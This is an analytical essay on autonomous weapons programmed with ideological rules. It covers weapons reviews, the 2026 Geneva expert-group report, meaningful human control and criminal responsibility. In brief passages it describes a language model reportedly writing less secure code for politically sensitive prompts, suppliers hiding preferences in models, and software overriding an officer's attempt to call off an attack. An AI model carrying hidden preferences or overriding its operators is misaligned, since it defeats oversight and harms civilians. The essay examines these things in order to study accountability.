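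Engineers could avoid the most violent doctrines by using religious rules only to block attacks, which Kwik and colleagues' framework would allow. Someone would still have to choose the rules, and one based on the 1139 ban would qualify. An inspector would also have to check whom each rule leaves unprotected.

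## Would weapons reviews or the proposed international rules catch an ideological rule?

A weapons review would probably catch the allegiance rule if honest reviewers saw it in writing. It could easily miss the weighting rule, a leaning the model had learned, or anything officials added later. The government that wanted the rule would also conduct the review, usually in secret. The rules states are discussing in Geneva would change little, because their clause on bias covers only unintended bias. Even the ICRC's stricter proposals would do little to restrict the weighting and loyalty rules.

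### How a weapons review works

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon must determine whether any international law that binds the state, including human rights treaties, would prohibit using the weapon in some or all circumstances. The Protocol leaves the procedure to each state. In the United States, lawyers in the service acquiring the weapon review it, while Sweden has a committee that includes technical and medical experts.

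Ukraine's delegate told the Geneva talks on 2 September 2026 that some parties to the Protocol have no procedure for reviewing weapons and some non-parties have an effective one, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, 2026). The United States never joined the Protocol but has reviewed its weapons since 1974.

Procedures differ, but a review usually goes through these steps:

1. The reviewers obtain a description of the weapon, including how it finds targets and where forces expect to use it.
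2. They check whether a treaty bans that kind of weapon, as one of the CCW's protocols bans blinding lasers.
3. They ask whether the weapon would by its nature cause unnecessary suffering, or whether forces could not direct it at a specific military target.
4. They study test results to judge whether forces could use it lawfully in the expected conditions. This is the hardest step for an autonomous weapon, because its software does part of what a soldier would otherwise do.
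5. They approve the weapon, reject it, or approve it with conditions, such as a ban on using it in towns.

Reviewers consider how forces expect to use a weapon, not every way someone could abuse it. Singapore relied on this principle in an earlier debate that week (United Nations, 2026). The limit is sensible, since a soldier can murder a prisoner with any lawful rifle. But a loitering munition could pass review with an ordinary library of radar signatures, and officials could then load a different target profile.

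### What the reviewers would find

If a government submitted a weapon whose target profile was a file of party members, the reviewers would only have to read the specification to find the ideological rule. No restriction on where or when to use the weapon would make that profile lawful, so they should reject it. They should approve the restraint rule, perhaps on condition that the software recounts the people nearby before a delayed strike.

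The weighting rule is harder to spot, because a test report would show every simulated strike within the official limit. Reviewers would have to think to ask for the unweighted estimates, or to rerun the same strike with bystanders of another religion.

Reviewers can't read a learned leaning as a formula, so they depend on tests. By a standard calculation, a tester would need about 400 trials for each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the rise in flawed code for Tibet that CrowdStrike found in DeepSeek-R1. Simulation makes this practical for a few communities, but a region may have dozens, and the tester has to know which ones to compare. Tests can also miss behaviour that training has tied to particular conditions if they never reproduce those conditions.

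Delegates in Geneva disagreed about how realistic tests should be. Mexico wanted conditions as unpredictable as real combat, partly because of possible algorithmic bias. Utrecht University's delegation wanted tests to represent the environments where forces would use the weapon. Britain replied that simulations may be unnecessary if other evidence shows how the weapon will perform. In a test for an ideological rule, the people matter as much as the terrain. If everyone in a simulated town has the same religion, the test cannot show whether the software treats religions differently.

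Reviewers might not notice the loyalty rule, because the software would contain only an ordinary credential check. They would discover the legal problem only if they asked who could stop the weapon after launch.

### When a software change needs a new review

Armed forces update software throughout a weapon's life, but Article 36 does not specify when a modified weapon becomes a new one. Under the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, the expert group in Geneva, states would review any modification that significantly changes how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or its anticipated effects. Halving the weight the software gives a community changes a single number, but it can double the deaths the software allows, so it would meet this standard.

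Ukraine called the clause a safeguard against misuse. But on 3 September the American delegation said it could not accept it, according to another United Nations (2026) transcript. Brazil, which considered the clause essential, recalled an earlier American suggestion that might offer a compromise. The suggestion concerned substantial changes to the circumstances in which forces can lawfully use the weapon. Russia considered one of the provisions on reviews redundant and wanted to delete it.

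The December draft is also inconsistent about which law applies, since states would check a new weapon against all international law but a modified one only against IHL. A reviewer who thought IHL's ban on adverse distinction does not cover attacks could therefore approve some uses of the weighting rule in an update, even if human rights law forbade them. Utrecht University's delegation, speaking also for the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, asked the group to apply the wider standard to both new and modified weapons.

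A target list that a unit loads before a mission might not count as a modification under any of these wordings, because the weapon would work as before. In that case, the unit could load the list without a review, though an attack using it would still be illegal if the list named civilians.

### Governments reviewing their own weapons

No international body conducts or checks these reviews. A government that wanted the allegiance rule would submit it to its own officials, who might lose their posts if they objected. In February 2025 Hegseth dismissed the most senior lawyers of the US Army and Air Force and said he did not want lawyers who acted as "roadblocks". The dismissals had no known connection to a weapons review, but lawyers in those services review American weapons.

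A review describes what a weapon cannot do, so governments have an ordinary reason to keep reviews secret. The December draft encourages states to exchange "relevant practices" voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. Britain thought this could build international confidence in the quality of reviews. But a state can describe its review procedure in detail without revealing what it has approved.

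Türkiye stated for the record on 4 September that nothing in the group's report should require states to share source code or training data, according to the United Nations transcript. An outside inspector would need those materials to find a hidden weight or a biased set of labels.

Foreign buyers are a partial check. A party that imports a weapon has its own duty to review it, and its lawyers have no reason to protect the exporter's doctrine. In the notice for a Geneva event, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026), SIPRI described procurement as the stage at which states conduct legal reviews and specify how people will interact with a weapon. A buyer could demand the weapon's code as a condition of sale, but the exporter could refuse.

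Even a review that the government controls creates some difficulty for it, because a lawyer may refuse to approve the weapon. Officials would then have to deceive the reviewers or replace them.

### American and European rules

Under the January 2023 version of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before forces receive them, in addition to legal reviews. An approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions or intended targets change substantially. This requirement would cover the allegiance rule and probably the weighting rule. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for an urgent military need, but not the legal review.

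The directive does not ban weapons that target people. It requires AI in weapons to follow the department's ethical principles. One of these is to minimise "unintended bias", which does not cover a bias that officials chose. Trump's national security memorandum of June 2026 called for an updated directive, so these details may change.

The European Union's AI Act bans systems that use biometric data, such as facial images, to infer a person's political opinions or religious beliefs, and this ban seems to fit the allegiance rule well. But the Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a government could put the same system into a weapon without violating it. The ban would apply if the army lent the system to ordinary police for law enforcement. The Act's preamble explains the exemption partly by describing international law as the more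 appropriate framework for AI and lethal force.

### The clause on bias

Under the December draft, states should prevent and mitigate unintended bias "as much as possible". A separate sentence covers automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

The word "unintended" excludes any rule a government adopts on purpose. Under the clause, a state should correct software that accidentally undercounts migrant workers, but the clause does not apply if the state deliberately programmed the software to count them at half.

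The drafters may have assumed that existing law already covers deliberate discrimination. It does cover the allegiance rule, and the same draft prohibits making civilians the object of an attack. But existing law only partly covers the weighting rule, because some cases depend on how the dispute about adverse distinction is resolved.

The clause could still help expose deliberate bias. A test measures how software treats different groups, whatever its designers intended, so a team looking for accidental bias would also find the weighting rule. Officials would then have to correct it or admit that it was deliberate.

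Several delegations proposed changes to the clause in September, but these concerned how strict it should be. Ukraine wanted "must" instead of "should" because it regards reducing bias as part of the duty to take precautions. Peru preferred "to the extent feasible" to "as much as possible". In March, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, had objected that the introduction to this part of the draft presents the measures as additions to states' legal obligations, and wanted the measures themselves to become legal rules. None of these changes would have extended the clause to deliberate bias.

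### What the September report lost

The group adopted its final report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) early on 5 September, though the official date is 4 September. The draft of 3 September included the clause on bias, which Peru and Armenia welcomed that day. Human Rights Watch does not list the clause among the provisions dropped from the final version, so it probably survived. The final report kept legal reviews, although Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that each state conducts them according to its own obligations.

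According to Human Rights Watch, the final version removed:

- references to the design and development of weapons
- the reference to ethical considerations
- references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability
- references to international law other than IHL

The first removal matters most here, because officials would put a doctrine into a weapon during design. The December draft required states to take its prohibitions into account when designing, developing and using weapons. The chair had already deleted a paragraph against manufacturing or transferring weapons that forces cannot use lawfully. At a session on 3 September, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, and that "should" might weaken existing duties (United Nations, 2026).

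Traceability would have been the most useful of the four technical terms for finding a doctrine. Britain's delegate said engineers use the term for the ability to reconstruct a system's history, the origin of its data and the logic behind its outputs. An investigator with records of these could learn who had labelled rescue workers or party members as militants. Utrecht University's delegation had suggested a simpler safeguard, a duty to keep operational logs.

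The term "explainability" was removed first, on 3 September, and the other three terms were removed before adoption. Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged states to keep all four. The report retains part of their substance. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair later told a preparatory meeting that the report requires people to be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects. A commander could meet that requirement by knowing what a weapon will probably hit, without knowing how its makers chose the training labels.

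Removing "ethical considerations" is less clearly a setback. The December draft called for "due regard" to them without specifying whose ethics counted, so both critics of the weighting rule and a government that presented its doctrine as ethics could have cited the phrase.

The narrower reference to law could matter when a government turns a weapon on its own people, where human rights law is most useful. It is unclear how narrow the final wording is. The chair said the report's requirement of human judgement ensures compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", which arguably includes some human rights law.

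Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text. Austria complained that "a few delegations" had brought up fundamental changes at the last minute. Other states shared some of the objections. Israel wanted the text to refer only to international humanitarian law, and Britain suggested dropping "traceable" because it overlapped with "explainable".

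### The November review conference

The CCW's parties met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed starting negotiations on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026).

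Early on Saturday 21 November, the conference gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to the Turkish news site Anews. The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". The Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that most countries supported binding rules and that the United States and Russia opposed them.

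By September, 76 states supported negotiations on a binding instrument. Seventy of them are parties to the CCW, a majority of its 128 parties. But the group works by consensus, so a single state can block a text. Austria warned in September that another mandate for discussion would not resolve the remaining disputes.

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and urged states to respond to a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. In October, 163 countries had supported that resolution in a committee of the UN General Assembly. Supporters could also write a treaty outside the CCW, where no single state could block it, but it would not bind governments that refused to join.

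### The ICRC's two limits

The ICRC (2026) wants a binding instrument to include two limits that the September draft lacked. One would prohibit autonomous weapons "designed or used to target humans directly". The other would allow the remaining autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature.

Under Additional Protocol I, an object can contribute to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use. A tank is military by nature, while a school can become a target by use if soldiers fire from it and normally becomes protected again when they leave. The ICRC told delegates in September that an autonomous weapon limited to targets that are military by nature is much less likely to strike something that has become civilian by the time of impact. An earlier draft included this limit, and the ICRC asked the group to restore it.

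| Rule | Ban on targeting people | Limit to objects that are military by nature |
|---|---|---|
| Allegiance rule | Removes it if the weapon targets members themselves | Also removes attacks on members' cars, homes and offices |
| Weighting rule | Leaves it for people near an object under attack | Leaves it, but prevents strikes on homes and other civilian buildings |
| Restraint rule | Leaves it | Leaves it, with fewer strikes to restrain |
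| Loyalty rule | Leaves it | Leaves it |

The two limits work better together. With only the ban on targeting people, a government might program a weapon to find the phones or cars of party members and argue that the weapon's profile describes objects rather than people. Critics could point to the words "used to target" as a good answer, but the argument could last for years. The second limit would settle it, because a private car is not military by nature.

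Neither limit would stop the weighting rule in a weapon that attacks tanks, since a tank can be parked beside a market. In 2021 the ICRC also suggested confining autonomous weapons to situations where no civilians are present. If states followed that suggestion strictly, there would be no civilians for the rule to discount.

The loyalty rule passes both tests easily. Drones that attack only armoured vehicles and obey only party-approved officers would be well suited to defeating a coup by a tank regiment. Under the December draft, states should ensure that someone can deactivate a weapon in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself. The draft does not specify which officers must be able to deactivate it, so a ruler could give that power only to loyal ones.

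### Objections to new binding rules

Russia repeated its opposition to new restrictions at the preparatory meeting in September. It said that IHL already applies in full, that states should choose their own methods of human control, and that these weapons could significantly reduce the harm of war. If Russia is right about the last point, a broad ban could lead to more civilian deaths. But that point assumes that the weapon is designed to select lawful targets, and a weapon with the allegiance rule would not be.

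Türkiye does not want the group's work to lead to a binding instrument or form the basis for one. It objected that the draft on legal reviews copied language from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which it has not joined. This is a fair complaint about procedure, since a state should not acquire treaty duties through a technical report, but it is not an argument against the content of the ICRC's limits.

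Some objections are about speed. Singapore pointed out that air defences may have only seconds to respond, too little time for a person to intervene. The ICRC's limits would largely not restrict such defences, because an incoming missile is not a person and is military by nature.

The limits would put armies at a military disadvantage in other situations. An army fighting a group that travels in ordinary pickup trucks could not use autonomous weapons against the trucks, which are civilian by nature, or against the fighters inside. Its opponents might then avoid military vehicles altogether. Supporters can reply that the army could still attack the trucks with weapons that a person directs, and that a machine is most likely to confuse fighters with civilians in this kind of war.

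The argument that existing law is enough is strongest for the allegiance rule, because a new treaty would only repeat that the rule is illegal. But to prove a violation under existing law, an investigator may have to show why a weapon selected its victims. Under the ICRC's proposed ban, the investigator would only have to show that the weapon targeted people, which is much easier to establish from a captured weapon or a sales brochure.

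A ban could also make these weapons harder to obtain for groups that would never review them. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the UN human rights office warned that armed groups and criminal organisations could increasingly acquire autonomous weapons that target people unless states prohibit them. A group like the Islamic State could then load its own list of enemies into such weapons.

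Any ban would still need someone to check compliance. The December draft relies on each state's "internal mechanisms" to investigate incidents. In September the chair shortened that provision to avoid interfering in states' internal affairs.

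## Who would control such a weapon, and who would answer for its killings?

A government could keep close control of a weapon that carried its doctrine, even a bad doctrine, because control depends on whose reasons the weapon follows. If officials wrote the doctrine as an explicit rule, a court could probably identify who was responsible for an unlawful killing more easily than if the weapon had malfunctioned. Identifying who was responsible would be harder if the weapon acted on a leaning that nobody had chosen or that a supplier had hidden. Even with good evidence, prosecutors might have no court that could try the case.

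### What counts as control

Many governments and campaigners want weapons to stay under "meaningful human control", which roughly means that people understand and influence them enough for the use of force to be a human decision. The term has no agreed legal definition. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) uses a narrow one that requires an operator to be able to intervene in the targeting decision at some point during the engagement. A weapon that nobody can stop after launch fails that test, regardless of the values built into it.

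The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) give a broader account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, adapting a theory of when people are responsible for their actions. On that theory, people must be able to respond to reasons for acting differently, which a phobia or a drug can prevent. The way they reach decisions must also be their own, which brainwashing can prevent. The paper turns these requirements into two conditions for a system made up of people, machines and procedures.

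Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call one condition "tracking". The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and its behaviour must change if the facts or those reasons change. If a commander wants to attack only when no children are present, the weapon must detect children and hold fire because of them. It must also respond to the right feature. They describe an image classifier that would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf, because most of its wolf photographs had snow in them and it told the two animals apart by the background.

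The other condition, "tracing", requires at least one person among the designers and users to understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. If the programmers know a weapon's limits but think the commanders are responsible, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, nobody meets the condition.

A weapon with the allegiance rule could meet both conditions. Suppose a minister wants the members of a party dead, the weapon recognises them reliably, and it spares anyone the minister removes from its list. The minister knows what the weapon will do and who will get the blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control while pursuing bad values. In their example, a commander carries out an unlawful attack by knowingly using a weapon that cannot comply with the law of war.

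A critic could object that hatred of a party is not a "relevant moral reason", so the weapon fails the tracking condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that people who disagree about norms may also disagree about whether a system meets that condition. But if only good reasons counted, "out of control" would just mean "immoral", and the term would no longer help distinguish a malfunction from a planned massacre.

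### Control exercised in advance

Supporters of encoded values can argue that programming a weapon exercises control in advance. A cabinet that spends weeks debating a rule may direct the use of force more carefully than a frightened soldier with two seconds to decide. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a similar argument by Roorda, who thinks commanders keep enough control if they follow a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, even if no operator is involved at the moment of attack. Both agree with him that control does not require someone to be close to the attack in time or space. This argument works well for the restraint rule, which a government can announce and a commander can read before launch.

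However, following a procedure does not guarantee that a commander understands the weapon. Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, lists questions a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon, including whether it can comply with the law where it would be deployed, whether the enemy could tamper with it and whether staff could switch it off in time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can answer all of them in practice. If the weapon also had a hidden doctrine, the general might not know to ask about it.

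Under the weighting rule, a colonel who sees only the reduced estimate of civilian deaths may approve a strike that he would otherwise have refused. Van den Hoven argued in earlier work that a pilot should check before take-off whether the aircraft's collision-avoidance system will let him do what he ought to do, and that designers should not make that check impossible or unduly difficult. A ministry that conceals the weight prevents the colonel from making such a check, and it controls the outcome through the weight although the colonel appears to control it.

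A commander might also know the encoded reasons and reject them. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) describes a proposal for ranking people's reasons in self-driving cars. The car follows the driver's immediate wish unless that wish conflicts with a more general aim. For example, if a driver takes the wheel but does not slow down for an obstruction, the car takes back control for safety. A weapon with the loyalty rule could use the same ranking, with the party's security as the general aim, to override a captain who tried to call off an attack. Whoever set the ranking would then have more control over the weapon than the captain giving the orders.

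Circumstances can also change after launch. Suppose a government releases weapons against a banned party's fighters and signs a peace agreement two days later. If the weapons have lost contact, they will go on attacking for reasons that nobody in the government still holds, just as old landmines can kill people after a war has ended. Under the tracking condition, this is a loss of control, even though the weapons are doing what their programmers intended.

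A doctrine may also fail to settle a case. Kozlovski points out that reasons often make neither of two options better, yet don't make them exactly equal. The standard example is the choice between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. A weapon's doctrine might require it to protect both worshippers and friendly troops without ranking them in a given case. The software would still need a way to choose, and an engineer would probably have written it. The cabinet could not honestly claim to have made that choice in advance.

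### Refusing orders and declining to fire

Soldiers have a duty to refuse manifestly unlawful orders, and their refusals can save lives. In October 1956 an Israeli battalion commander ordered border police to shoot Arab villagers who broke a curfew, although many were at work and did not know about the curfew. Officers in several villages let people return home. The unit at Kafr Qasim obeyed and killed about fifty people. Identical autonomous weapons would have carried out the order in every village.

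Software can refuse some orders. Arkin's ethical governor would block an attack that broke one of its stored prohibitions. Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, suggest that a future robot might be able to refuse an order that appeared manifestly unlawful, or even one that appeared immoral. But a government that wanted the allegiance rule would also decide what its weapons could refuse. Soldiers, by contrast, have convictions that the government did not give them. The nearest equivalent in software is a model trained by an outside supplier, which helps explain why Claude's values worried the Pentagon.

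Shany and Shereshevsky make a different argument, about lawful force. They assume that autonomous weapons will follow the law at least as well as people do. The law of war permits soldiers to kill enemy combatants but never requires them to. George Orwell wrote that during the Spanish Civil War he did not shoot at an enemy soldier running along a trench holding up his trousers, partly because the man no longer looked like a "Fascist". An unsupervised weapon could attack every lawful target it found. Shany and Shereshevsky think that the freedom not to fire is part of human dignity, even if a soldier uses it on a whim. This freedom also lets the person under attack hope to be spared.

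They concede that the argument might fail if autonomous weapons greatly reduced suffering, and that it would be weaker if engineers built weapons that held back from some lawful attacks. A weapon that follows the restraint rule would be a simple example. Shany and Shereshevsky reply that programmed mercy would still follow a script. This is true, but a soldier who survives because of the restraint rule has gained as much as the man Orwell spared. Human discretion is also risky, because a soldier who is free to show mercy may instead act out of anger or cruelty. The argument is a good reason to let a person stop an attack, but a weaker reason to reject encoded restraint.

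Shany and Shereshevsky also look for a legal duty to keep human control, and find more support for one in human rights law than in IHL. In 2019 the Human Rights Committee, of which Shany was then a member, said that weapons lacking human compassion and judgement raise difficult questions about the right to life, and that states should not use them unless they have established that the use is lawful. Shany and Shereshevsky concede that the statement does not clearly create a duty of human control, and that states may not accept their reading.

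They do not apply their argument to decision-support systems, where an officer may defer to the software under pressure but can still say no. This distinction is rather formal. Under the weighting rule, for example, the officer can refuse the strike but does not know the fact that would make him want to refuse.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) introduced the idea, in *The responsibility gap*, that nobody may be responsible for what a machine does. With an ordinary machine, users can learn what to expect from the operating manual, so they take responsibility for normal use and the manufacturer is responsible for defects. But a machine that learns during use can change its own rules. In one of his examples, a lift that learns from a building's traffic leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted the delay.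 Matthias concludes that in such cases nobody has enough control over the machine to be fairly held responsible.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies this problem to war. He imagines an intelligent aircraft that knowingly bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, for reasons of its own such as the military burden of guarding prisoners. Sparrow concludes, in a passage quoted in Danaher's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (2017), that the more autonomous the machine is, the harder it is to blame its designers or the commanding officer, and that nobody can punish the machine. He thinks an army fights justly only if someone can answer for each death. Without that, he writes, it treats its enemies like vermin. He also thinks the families of those killed are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He therefore considers using such weapons unethical.

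Sparrow describes an aircraft that has its own values and revises them through experience, and he contrasts such an agent with one whose actions are determined by other people's ends. A weapon that carries out the allegiance rule is the second kind, because it attacks party members to serve the ends of the ministry that listed them. Matthias's argument also doesn't apply if engineers write the rule explicitly. He notes that people can inspect and correct the knowledge in a system built from explicit rules, whereas they can only deduce what a neural network has learned from how it behaves.

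Intent may be easier to prove than after a malfunction, because a written rule leaves records of who wrote and approved it. Anyone who had read a test report predicting that most of the dead would be civilians would find it hard to claim surprise. If officials received complaints and released the next version unchanged, that would also be evidence of what they wanted. A malfunction leaves records too, but they usually show carelessness at most.

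A written allegiance rule could be important evidence at trial. The International Criminal Court in The Hague tried Laurent Gbagbo, a former president of Côte d'Ivoire, over violence after the 2010 election, on charges that included political persecution. Prosecutors asked the judges to infer a policy of attacking civilians from patterns of violence and other circumstantial evidence. The judges acquitted him in 2019 because the majority found that this evidence did not prove such a policy. An allegiance rule with a president's recorded approval could have provided much of the missing proof.

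The government would own such records and could delete them. An entry might also refer to "category 4" without naming the party. A minister's signature shows that he approved a document, but he may have signed hundreds that week without reading them.

Other philosophers think that armed forces can close the gap even for less predictable weapons. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the chain of command offers a way to settle who is responsible. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that the holder of a prestigious office should agree in advance to take responsibility for whatever the weapon does. Such an agreement could support compensation, a resignation or a public apology, but not a murder conviction, because agreeing to take the blame does not show that a person intended the killing. A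 ruler could also appoint a scapegoat to the office.

*Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative*, as its full title puts it, is about mistakes in targeting.

This 2025 reply to the lawyer Kevin Jon Heller calls accountability gaps for such mistakes inevitable. That conclusion does not apply to killings under the allegiance rule, because they would not be mistakes.

### Where the gap returns

Responsibility is again hard to assign when a weapon's software has learned an ideological leaning that nobody chose. Suppose a planning model consistently underestimates harm to one community because of patterns in its training data. If the engineers did not intend this and their tests missed it, a court could at most find that they had been careless. But if later tests reveal the leaning and officials keep using the model, they do so knowing what it will do, and investigators can ask who received the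 results and when.

A supplier's hidden preference is different because someone at the company chose it, but that person would be hard to find. CrowdStrike could not determine why DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code after politically sensitive prompts, and investigators might be equally unable to tell sabotage from an accident of training. The officers who used the weapon could truthfully say they knew nothing about the preference.

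Responsibility can also disappear because different people know different things. Under the weighting rule, an engineer knows that the software counts some deaths as half but may never hear about a particular strike. The colonel knows about the strike but sees the wrong death count. Kozlovski discusses a similar case from another group of philosophers, in which a manager rejects a job applicant on the advice of accredited software. He has good reason to trust the software and cannot see that it is biased against Black women. On their analysis, he is not to blame for the discrimination. He also cannot explain it, and it does not reflect his values. The colonel has the same excuse, but the official who ordered the weighting does not.

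### Which crimes the rules could involve

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the ICC, generally requires intent and knowledge for criminal responsibility (Article 30). People intend a result if they mean to cause it or know that it will happen in the ordinary course of events, so knowing only that it might happen is not enough.

Intentionally directing an attack against civilians is a war crime in wars between states and in civil wars. An official who uses the allegiance rule commits this crime if he knows that the party members are civilians. He might claim that he thought they were all fighters, but his own intelligence files could show otherwise.

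The weighting rule fits this crime poorly, because the weapon aims at a military target. The closer charge is launching an attack in the knowledge that it will cause "clearly excessive" civilian harm. The word "clearly" sets a higher standard than IHL does, so a strike that kills 12 people under a limit of 10 would often not qualify. The Rome Statute also lists the crime of causing excessive harm only for wars between states, so a government could use the weighting rule in a civil war and violate IHL repeatedly without committing it.

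Persecution is the crime against humanity of intentionally and severely depriving people of fundamental rights because of their group's identity. It covers political and religious groups. The persecution must be connected with another crime under the Statute, such as murder, and form part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians that follows a state's or an organisation's policy. The accused must know about that attack. Persecution does not require an armed conflict, so the charge could apply if a government used drones against opposition supporters in peacetime.

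The allegiance rule would be strong evidence of both the policy and the reason for choosing the victims. International judges have accepted that victims can include people the attacker wrongly believed belonged to the group, which matters when a weapon relies on proxies to identify members. The weighting rule is a harder case, because strikes on military targets are not obviously an attack on a civilian population. Prosecutors would have a stronger argument if planners had chosen targets in the disfavoured community's districts because deaths there counted for less.

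Genocide means killing people, or committing certain other acts against them, with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. States left political groups out of the 1948 Genocide Convention, and the Rome Statute uses the same list, so killing every member of a political party is not in itself genocide. But officials could still be guilty of genocide if nearly all the party's members share one faith and the officials use the membership list to find and kill believers.

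Intent to destroy is difficult to prove. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, will infer it from a pattern of conduct only if no other inference is reasonable. A rule naming a sect as a target would be much stronger evidence than a pattern of conduct, though officials might say they wanted to drive the sect out, not destroy it. Giving a community's deaths half the weight of others shows contempt for its members, but does not by itself show intent to destroy them.

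### The possible defendants

A **political leader** who orders the allegiance rule is criminally responsible only if he intends the attacks or knows that they will follow. If he did not give the order, he can still be responsible as a civilian superior for crimes within his authority and control, provided he knew about them or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them, and failed to act. The main obstacle is getting him into court. Serving presidents are immune from prosecution in other countries' courts but not before the ICC, which relies on states to make arrests. Mongolia, an ICC member, did not arrest Vladimir Putin when he visited in September 2024, despite the court's warrant for him.

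A **military commander** who launches the weapon knowing what the rule does has the same intent as the leader. Commanders can also be liable if they knew or should have known about crimes by forces under their effective control and failed to prevent or punish them. The lower "should have known" standard looks useful for the weighting rule, since a careful commander might have questioned the estimates.

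The law on command responsibility concerns crimes committed by people. A weapon cannot commit a crime, so a prosecutor would have to find a human subordinate who did, and the person who set the weight may work in a ministry outside the colonel's command. Buchan and Tsagourias, cited by Shany and Shereshevsky, have proposed a form of command liability for what autonomous weapons do. The charge can fail even when the troops are human. In 2018 ICC appeal judges acquitted the Congolese commander Jean-Pierre Bemba, partly because the trial judges had not properly considered how hard it was for him to investigate troops in another country.

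The loyalty rule makes it hard to hold anyone responsible for a killing. In the school bus example, the captain is not responsible, because she tried to stop the weapon, and the colonel who launched it may have known nothing about the bus. The officials who denied her the power to stop it accepted a risk, but to convict them the ICC would need proof that they knew civilians would die in the ordinary course of events.

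To be convicted, an **operator** must also have acted with intent and knowledge. This is the main obstacle, because the screen may show only "target confirmed", and an honest mistake of fact is a defence if it means that the operator lacked the required intent or knowledge. An operator who knows that the targets are party members cannot use orders as a defence, because under the Rome Statute orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity are always manifestly unlawful.

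A **developer** who writes the rule would usually face a charge of assisting the crime. Under the Rome Statute, a person is liable for aiding a crime only if they did so "for the purpose of facilitating" it, and an engineer may argue that his purpose was to keep his job. A separate provision covers people who intentionally contribute to a group's crime, knowing what the group intends. Either charge is much harder to prove against the maker of a general-purpose model that an army later adapted.

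Earlier trials of suppliers suggest that courts consider what a defendant knew and whether he had influence over the supplies. In 1946 a British military court sentenced Bruno Tesch and his deputy to death for supplying poison gas that they knew the SS was using to kill people. It acquitted a technician at the firm after hearing that he had no influence over the supplies. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted the businessman Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling Iraq chemicals that it used to make mustard gas. The judges acquitted him of complicity in genocide because prosecutors had not proved that he knew of any genocidal intent. A programmer could know that a weapon will kill party members without knowing that officials are using party membership to identify a religious group.

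A **state** is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if they exceed their orders, and Additional Protocol I requires it to pay compensation where appropriate. International law doesn't generally require proof of a state's intent, though particular rules, such as the ban on genocide, do. This closes much of the accountability gap, because if a supplier's hidden preference makes an army's weapon violate IHL, the victims' country can hold the army's state responsible without identifying the engineer.

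The main obstacle is finding a court, because the ICJ can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. The Genocide Convention gives the court jurisdiction over most of the states that have joined it, and in 2007 the court found that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide at Srebrenica. China and the United States have opted out of that provision. The Convention also does not protect people targeted for belonging to a political party. Crootof, whom Shany and Shereshevsky cite, has suggested a system of "war torts" to deal with harm that autonomous weapons cause. Compensation would help survivors, but the officials who wrote the rule could remain in office.

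### The reach of the International Criminal Court

The ICC tries individuals, not states or companies. It can normally act only if the crime took place on a member's territory or the accused is a member's citizen. China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States are not members, but their citizens can still face charges for crimes on a member's territory. The court must also leave a case to national authorities that are genuinely investigating or prosecuting it.

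These limits matter most when a government that has not joined the ICC uses the allegiance rule against its own citizens at home. The court could then act only if that government accepted its jurisdiction or the United Nations Security Council referred the situation. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto a referral, as Russia and China did over Syria in 2014.

National courts can sometimes try such crimes wherever they took place. In 2021 a Frankfurt court convicted an Iraqi member of the Islamic State of genocide against the Yazidis, although the crimes took place abroad and neither he nor his victims were German. Greece had arrested him and extradited him to Germany. A court could not arrest an official who never left a country that protected him, and it might not be able to obtain the source code and approval records that could prove his guilt.

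## If an encoded value is lawful, can it still be wrong?

A lawful rule can still be wrong, because the law of war contains only the limits that states could agree on. The allegiance rule is already illegal, so ethics matters most for the restraint rule, the loyalty rule and the few uses of the weighting rule that may be lawful. The best ethical objection is that a doctrine-based rule governs people who could reasonably reject the doctrine. This objection is serious for the loyalty rule and mild for the restraint rule. Two common defences, that no weapon is neutral and that armies indoctrinate their soldiers, do little to answer it.

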